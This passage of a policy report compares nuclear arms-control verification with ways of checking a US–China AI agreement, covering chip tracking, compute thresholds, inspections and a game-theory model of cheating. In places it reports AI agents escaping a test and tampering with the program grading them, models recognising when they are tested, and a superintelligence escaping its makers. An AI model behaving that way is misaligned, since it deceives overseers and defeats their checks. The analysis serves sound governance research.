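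Punishment has a more mixed record. It helped disarm Iraq, which had lost a war, and bring Iran to a deal that also offered it something in return. It failed against North Korea, whose government was willing to let its people suffer and could rely on China to keep its economy going. Bombing ended Syria's programme, which depended on a single reactor. In Iran, bombing wrecked the known enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to trace material they had previously measured to a tenth of a kilogram. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that attacks have set the programme back but cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. One European official told Reuters that the campaign had made the nuclear problem worse.

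These cases include only governments that risked cheating, not any that the threat of a penalty deterred. Miller pointed out the same gap in the record of American sanctions. In 2025 IAEA inspectors worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026). Almost all of this work passed without a dispute.

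Not all 179 states are successes of deterrence. Most had no interest in a bomb, and for many the agency can say only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. The record also omits undiscovered cheating. Inspectors had reported no violations by Iraq before 1991, or by Libya before it confessed.

### A lesson for AI

In June 2025, during the first bombing campaign against Iran, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA may be necessary but would not be sufficient. The IAEA had access to Iran's facilities and a reputation for neutrality, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". Even when inspectors establish the facts, he argues, governments still have to decide what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules. Brundage supports the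 idea of an AI agency and thinks compute would be easier to track than nuclear material. He also thinks the 2015 nuclear deal might have prevented the crisis if it had survived.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. In AI, an agency might track the ten largest data centres and still miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

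Time may be the biggest difference between enforcing nuclear rules and enforcing AI rules. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that there would be time for diplomacy after inspectors reported a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take only hours, minutes or even seconds, while others might take months, but he acknowledges that nobody knows. He suggests that AI systems might do some of the auditing at that speed. But faster auditing would not by itself make governments respond faster, as the long wait for Iran's referral showed.

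## Whether compliance with AI rules can be checked

Before the bombing of June 2025, IAEA inspectors could account for Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Today, inspectors with access to data centres could count AI chips at least as reliably. Finding out what the chips were computing would be much harder, and most methods for doing this without exposing trade secrets do not work yet. Counting chips would also be of little help in checking some proposed rules, such as limits on research.

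### From uranium to chips

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools the IAEA uses to judge whether a state is keeping its safeguards commitments, and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The agency compares what the state declares with what inspectors collect and with outside information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to match evidence the state does not control.

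Most of the work is the material accounting that Grossi described. Each plant gives the agency an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of its nuclear material. The recorded and measured amounts rarely match exactly, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore work out whether ordinary error could explain the difference.

A data centre could supply a similar list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Chips are easier to count than uranium powder because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Krawec still rates the feasibility of such lists as low for now, because no international body has the authority to demand them.

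The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before use in a bomb, the goal is about a year. The nearest AI equivalent is a compute threshold. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given AI ability.

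Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Seals and cameras in a data centre could likewise show whether anyone had added or removed chips. They would not show what programs the chips were running, because programs arrive by cable.

Nuclear inspectors cannot measure every fuel rod in a large store, so they test a random sample large enough to give them a good chance of noticing if a significant quantity is missing. AI inspectors could similarly pick entries at random from a company's computing records and rerun the work. Nuclear inspectors also swab surfaces for uranium particles, which can survive for years and which pointed to undeclared work in Iran and Syria. AI inspectors would have no comparable evidence to look for, because once an operator clears a chip's memory,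 the chip keeps no lasting trace of what it calculated.

Under the voluntary protocol on more intrusive inspections, the IAEA can ask to visit a place at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if its inspectors are already on the site. A company could not easily move tens of thousands of chips out of a building in a day, but it could stop a forbidden training run and delete the files. Short-notice visits would therefore be much better at finding undeclared hardware than forbidden training runs.

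Krawec thinks the easiest tool to copy is the IAEA's database of public information. Software searches twice a day for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, labels each item by country and facility, and passes it to analysts to check. Independent researchers could build an AI version from model releases, patents and records of chip shipments, and they wouldn't need any government's consent. It would miss anything kept secret, but it could help inspectors decide where to look.

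### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how rival governments could check large-scale AI computing, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre really did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, and that the data centre did nothing else. They would also need some assurance that nobody was running a hidden data centre. Drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

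- Security features inside the chips would keep a protected record of what the chips had run.
- Devices on the network cables would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors could then estimate how much computing the building had done and see whether the declared work accounted for all of it.
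- Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward employees who privately reported violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.
- National intelligence agencies would search for hidden sites and secret plans, using intercepted communications, hacking and informants.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, since they need no new technology. But whistleblowing works only if somebody who knows about the violation reports it, and a small, loyal team might keep the secret. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade the other three layers until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

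Security features inside chips are a particular problem for the United States and China, because inspectors have to trust whoever made the chip. Each country might suspect that the other's chips contained a backdoor. Separate devices attached to the chips would partly avoid this, since engineers from both countries could examine them before installation.

### What works now

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 hardware methods by how close they were to use. Its ratings, together with the assessments by Baker and colleagues, give this picture of the main options:

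| Method | What it could detect | What a rival could learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Missing or undeclared chips | Size and layout of the data centre | Usable now |
| Power and cloud-billing records | Heavy, sustained use of chips | Scale and timing of the work | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| Classifying work from power and network patterns | Training passed off as other work | Broad type of work | Works with cooperative owners; unproven against cheats |
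| Timed signals that locate a chip | Chips moved to another country | Approximate location | Needs engineering |
| Re-running samples of logged work | False entries in the log | Code and data, unless both sides trust the computers used | Needs research |
| Taps on network cables | Work that differs from the declaration | Possibly models and data, if the tap is insecure | Needs research |
| Protected records inside chips | Which program and model ran | Little if secure; possibly the model itself if not | Exists on single chips, but not to the standard a treaty needs |
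| Meters inside chips | Total operations | Amount of computing | No working prototype |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Deliberate deception, hidden projects | Whatever the staff disclose | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres | Whatever the agency can find without consent | In use for other purposes |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the methods an international treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter inside each chip would be the most direct check on a compute threshold. The paper cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

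Locating chips is easier. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then answer in its place.

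Software can often recognise AI training from a computer cluster's power use and network traffic. In tests on data from an MIT computing centre, it was right 95 percent of the time across ten types of model. At that rate, it would mislabel about 500 jobs in a data centre that ran 10,000. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when an owner disguises training as something else.

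A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A greater danger is that a manufacturer could build the same secret weakness into every chip. For tampering by the owner, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests the standard used for IAEA seals, which do not have to prevent tampering as long as inspectors can be confident of finding evidence of it later.

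These ratings come from published research, not from trials in which someone tried to cheat. IFP, an American think tank, reported in 2026 that most of the promising technologies had not reached a working prototype, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide worked on the problem. It proposes a competition in which teams would each receive a small cluster of AI chips and make mock agreements about how to use them. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement undetected or proved that another team had broken one. IFP also wants industry to build a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify. A prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier data centre but more than most university laboratories could afford.

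### Using access in place of technology

If governments wanted an agreement before the verification technology was ready, they could give inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Chips that could prove their own location would spare a country from admitting foreign inspectors. Without them, inspectors could visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed.

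Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards, as the 2025 draft treaty would. They would not rely on finding secret data centres, because a cheat could divide a training run among many ordinary-looking buildings. Tracking would work best for chips made after monitoring began. Inspectors would have to find existing chips through declarations and searches, and smugglers have already moved many of them.

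Inspectors could also restrict what chips are used for by limiting the capacity of the cables that connect them. During training, chips continually exchange large updates, while a finished model answering questions sends out only small amounts of text. A group of 128 chips might therefore have fast connections within the group but a very slow one to the outside, enough for answers but too little for normal large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would have to enter the building and monitor the hardware, but they would not need to see any code.

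Newer training methods weaken this check. In the INTELLECT-1 project, computers in different places synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, inspectors will have to set much stricter limits on the cables or monitor many more small sites.

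A third option is to re-run samples of the declared work. The two countries would need a small data centre that both trusted not to leak, so that neither handed code to a rival. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Another option is to enclose each chip with a secure processor that monitors it and destroys it if anyone tampers with the enclosure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed the idea as lacking a working prototype.

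Scher and Thiergart conclude that many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon, but their analysis assumes strong political will. Relying on inspectors' access instead of technology would require governments to agree to let them in. Large data centres are harder to hide than the Soviet atomic plants of 1946, so inspectors would be less likely to reveal new targets for bombing. Countries would worry more about what inspectors might learn inside, such as how a company trains its models or what the armed forces use them for.

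### How many chips, and how many samples

A developer would have to keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, so the run needs 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds of chip time. The result is consistent with an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* by Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, that a run ten times larger would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more.

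If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of six each year, the developer would need about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two. At the H100's 2025 price, those 800 chips would cost about $25 million, down from about $900 million for the original number. They would need around one megawatt of electricity, about what a large office building uses, down from around 40. If the computing needed fell by a factor of three each year, the rate that the commentary on the 2025 draft treaty cites, the developer would need about 9,600 chips after one year and 3,200 after two.

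These figures apply to repeating an old result. Developers at the frontier can use the same improvements and still gain from having more chips, so large data centres would still be worth monitoring. But some abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen, remain dangerous when they are no longer new. To control those, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters each year. After two years at the sixfold rate, the run in this example would use fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to monitor.

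Sampling scales much better than checking a whole log. Suppose that 1 percent of a company's logged work is forbidden, and that inspectors recognise forbidden work whenever they pick it. Each random sample has a 99 percent chance of missing it. The chance that 300 samples all miss it is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of catching the company. If each sample covers an equal amount of computing, 300 samples give about the same chance for a log of almost any length.

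At the speed assumed above, though, a data centre with 100,000 chips performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, and 1 percent of that would be enough to train DeepSeek's V3. If the company kept its forbidden work to 0.1 percent, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for the same confidence.

The result also depends heavily on whether inspectors recognise a violation when they sample it. If they recognised only one in ten, 300 samples would catch the company about 26 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues list recognising violations as an unsolved problem, since a developer could write code or data to pass a partial re-run. Sampling a log also can't find work that the company never logged. To find unlogged work, inspectors would have to compare the log with the total computing that the chips could have done.

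### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Belfield had called 10<sup>26</sup> the emerging standard two years earlier, but a rule that applied only above that threshold would have missed most of the models this leading company released that year.

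backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The post adds that the totals include the later stages of training, so Anthropic had not simply left those out. Another user replied that the company's largest models may still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. Even so, a capable model below the threshold can do harm whether or not a larger one exists.

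Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they would cancel out this tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

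Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways:

- They can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls under the limit.
- They can improve an existing model with extra training that typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing.
- They can split a run among several cloud companies. One analysis showed that a developer could in theory disguise a run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup>.
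- They can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which improves its performance without adding to its training total.

Inspectors could catch some of this by adding up the computing used in related training runs and requiring cloud companies to share records. But the last method shifts computing from training to use, where a limit on training does not apply.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Because loss measures the result of training, it would reflect algorithmic improvements that a count of training operations misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than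 between 2022 and 2025.

Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. It could also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks can teach a model to chase scores in harmful ways.

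Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. Inspectors could not learn any of this by counting chips. A compute threshold may still help governments decide which developers to examine, if they revise it often and do not treat every model below it as safe.

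### Rules on testing, release and research

Inspectors checking compliance with a testing rule would first have to confirm that a company had tested the same model it released. Some Nvidia chips, including the H100, can already run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments could agree on a test and run it there without the developer revealing the model or the inspectors revealing their questions. The chip could also confirm that the tested model matched the one in use. Existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government, and the H100's protection does not extend to the thousands of chips in a frontier training run.

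Even a genuine test may not show whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a problem inspectors faced under a 1987 treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts in both countries could agree on what a neutron reading meant, but experts today have no comparable measurement of whether an AI system will cause harm. Kaplan noted that newer models are better at recognising when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

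Inspectors can easily check some rules on releasing AI models. When a company offers a model to the public, they can use it themselves and see whether it was released before its tests were complete. But a company can use a new model internally for months without telling anyone. To monitor private use, inspectors would need to know where every copy was. Scher and Thiergart propose strong security to keep the model's files inside one data centre, which inspectors would watch closely. This would not work for an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

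Research is the hardest activity to monitor, because a promising idea may begin with a small experiment on a few chips. Companies could make declarations about it, as states do about uranium. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes some figures that Anthropic has published voluntarily:

- Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August 2026.
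- Online monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents.
- Safety work took 6 percent of the computing that the company spent on AI research and development in one week of July.

Inspectors could compare such figures over time, but the company decides what counts as leading a project or as safety work. Outsiders would need access to its internal records to check the figures.

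METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had that kind of access to Anthropic in 2026. It analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. So outsiders can learn important things about a company's research that its own account does not make clear. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and its redactions limited how much detail METR could publish about the speed-up. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A Chinese company would have the same reasons to withhold such details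 from an American inspector.

Anthropic's restraint shows why compliance is hard to check. Besides delaying its next training run, the company has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original training schedule and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. An evaluator inside the company could examine the schedule and the records of the model's use, but would still have to judge the purpose of each project. That is difficult because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

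IFP suggests having an AI inspector do some of the checking. It would read a company's secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. It could examine far more material than human inspectors and reveal much less to a rival. Both governments would first have to be confident that nobody had trained it to overlook violations. They would also need evidence that it would behave honestly, since the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 had tried to tamper with the program grading them.

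## What could hold the United States and China to an agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons through treaties with each other, which the UN neither checked nor enforced. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which restricted missile defences, the UN's only task was to register the text (Article XVI). Each government watched the other and decided for itself how to respond to a violation. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably have to work the same way, since either country could veto a penalty in the Security Council.

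### From satellites to resident inspectors

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting such missiles down, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains that these limits left each country able to retaliate, which gave both less reason to build more missiles.

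Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side checked the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which the treaty called "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with this equipment or deliberately hide things from it. Neither had to admit inspectors, because silos and large radars are visible from above and take years to build.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could easily lose track of the many missiles that travelled on trucks, so the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists reports that from July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside one at Magna, Utah, to check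 the vehicles that came out. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range warheads each and allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. Its successor with Russia, New START, lowered the limit to 1,550 in 2018. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that the new treaty had fewer inspections but that each covered more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, both sides still collected most of their information by their own means, such as satellites, and used inspections to confirm what the other had declared.

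### What each side could do about cheating

The ABM Treaty set up a joint commission where either side could raise suspicions. The commission could not impose penalties, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. A government dissatisfied with the answers could refuse to sign further agreements, build weapons of its own, or leave the treaty on six months' notice.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that whenever the United States raised a concern, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or gave a satisfactory explanation. Resolving the most serious case took six years. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that in July 1983 an American satellite spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inside the Soviet Union, after several years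 of construction. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

In 1988 the United States said new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. It also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was an "open violation". He told critics at home that dismantling it would save the treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The two countries signed START less than two years later.

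The threat worked because the Soviet Union wanted the next treaty. But its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted better relations generally, so it is hard to say how much the threat achieved by itself. The late discovery did little harm because an unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no military advantage.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and talks in 2016 and 2017 did not settle the dispute. The United States considered building missiles of its own to give Russia a reason to compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. It left the treaty in 2019. The United States had already left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. It gave the required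 notice and broke no rule, so better verification would not have prevented that withdrawal.

### The end of New START

New START broke down in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

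Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States wants a new treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal. China answered that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in November to a dialogue on nuclear risks, but negotiations on limits had not begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

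Inspections under New START stopped because of a pandemic and then because of the war in Ukraine, neither of which had anything to do with the treaty's limits. A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt an AI agreement in the same way. China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a first meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

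### When does cheating pay?

A small model from game theory shows how quickly a government must discover cheating for an agreement to last. Time runs in equal periods, and a government's gains in each period depend on what both sides are doing:

- R is what it gets while both sides keep the agreement.
- T is what it gets while it cheats and the other side does not know.
- P is what it gets in an open race.

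T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A government values each period at a fraction, d, of the one before, because the future is uncertain and leaders are impatient. The other side discovers cheating after L periods, and both sides then race permanently.

A government that keeps the agreement collects R / (1 − d) in total. One that cheats collects T for L periods and P ever after, which comes to (T × (1 − d<sup>L</sup>) + P × d<sup>L</sup>) / (1 − d). Keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as cheating if:

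d<sup>L</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.53 if discovery takes six periods and 0.48 if it takes seven, so restraint holds only if discovery takes six periods or fewer. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if discovery takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven.

Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

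| Change from the example | Longest delay at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| Leaders care less about the future (d = 0.8) | 3 periods |
| Penalties make the time after discovery worse (P = −1) | 10 periods |
| The cheater keeps part of its advantage and gets 2 per period after discovery | 3 periods |
| The cheater keeps an advantage worth 3 or more per period | None |

The last row shows the central worry about AI. If cheating brings a lasting advantage worth at least R per period, the cheater gets more than R until the other side finds out and at least R afterwards, so it gains from cheating whenever L is one period or more. Detection can then save the agreement only if it comes before the cheater has gained the advantage.

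Nuclear arms control rarely faced this problem. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles or an illegal radar would not have let either one dominate the other. Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins overall, and a government that believes this will place itself in the last row of the table. The short leads in AI so far suggest otherwise. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. But a country whose AI could greatly speed up its own AI research might keep its lead for longer.

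The model also assumes that the cheater controls what it builds. If a secretly trained superintelligence escaped its makers, they would be worse off than in an ordinary race, and cheating would make no sense. Governments convinced of this danger would therefore need less policing. The model's numbers are invented, and nobody can measure R or T for a real government.

### Inspections that reveal too much

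Detecting cheating early usually requires close inspection, which can leave the inspected state more vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming cost about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016. In their mathematical model, one state could arm and another wants assurance that it has not. Monitoring must reveal enough to make secret arming too risky, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. When the least monitoring that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would gain from one.

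Coe and Vaynman derive three predictions from the model and test them on past negotiations:

- **If satellites and spies can see enough, states can agree without inspections.** The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s covered large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough, and SALT succeeded in 1972.
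- **If inspections are necessary but reveal little else, states can agree to them.** In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF Treaty. American officials later realised that they could not accept this themselves. The final treaty allowed access to far fewer sites. At the monitored Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted ones worked.
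- **If the necessary inspections would reveal too much, there will be no agreement.** Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how weak it was. A British minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons left after the mid-1990s, yet he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that protected him. That office had hidden his weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used the inspectors' findings against him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

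The model predicts that without this conflict between reassurance and security, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could watch everything and report cheating as it began, so the other side would be no worse off than without an agreement. Both sides would save the cost of arming. This is also the only way to avoid the problem of a lasting advantage.

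Coe and Vaynman's cases cover nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of it. Other researchers put more weight on domestic politics or on leaders' belief that nuclear superiority was worth having. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a treaty mainly because the other side will not accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. The documents show that leaders repeatedly worried about exposure. But adequate monitoring does not guarantee that an agreement will last. Japan abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s even though its rivals could still count its ships.

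The conflict would be mild for some AI rules and severe for others. A limit on the size of data centres would be close to SALT, because data centres are visible by satellite. A limit on what developers may train would need more revealing checks, so it would be closer to the talks on air forces, which failed partly because nobody could easily tell civilian aircraft production from military.

A slowdown may also need less monitoring than a halt. Coe and Vaynman observe that inspection can be less strict under a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than under a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. Likewise, a small secret AI project would gain less on a rival that was still advancing than on one that had stopped.

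A neutral inspection agency could learn a country's secrets and tell the other side only whether that country was complying. This may be the best reason to include an international agency in a US–China agreement, even if it had no power to punish violations. Both countries would have to trust the agency, though, and American intelligence penetrated the UN's inspections in Iraq. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would not provide this protection, because it would send all inspection data to both governments.

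### Cutting off chips

Penalties could also discourage cheating. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so they could restrict China's access if it broke the agreement. China has no similar control over the American chip supply, so this penalty would enforce only China's promises.

The United States could use chip export controls to penalize China for cheating only if cheating led to stricter controls than China would otherwise face. China is already under export controls, so the United States would have to relax some of them when the agreement began or keep tighter ones in reserve.

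Washington has been changing its export controls for reasons unrelated to an AI agreement. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some advanced chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and by December it had approved a more capable chip, the H200, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, restricting overseas data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly. If Washington sells access for revenue and withdraws it after a scandal, Beijing has little reason to think that keeping an AI agreement will determine what it can buy.

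Each restriction also weakens the pressure by giving China another reason to make its own chips. Beijing has already avoided buying the H200 in order to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

American companies have a related hold over Chinese ones, which learn from their models, methods and published research. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this learning. If American companies delayed releasing their models by six months, Chinese companies would have about six months less of American work to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies and still keep its lead, perhaps without an agreement. The estimate is uncertain, since Chinese companies might make more discoveries of their own if they had fewer to copy. It still weakens the common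 argument that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

### Threatening to restrict trade

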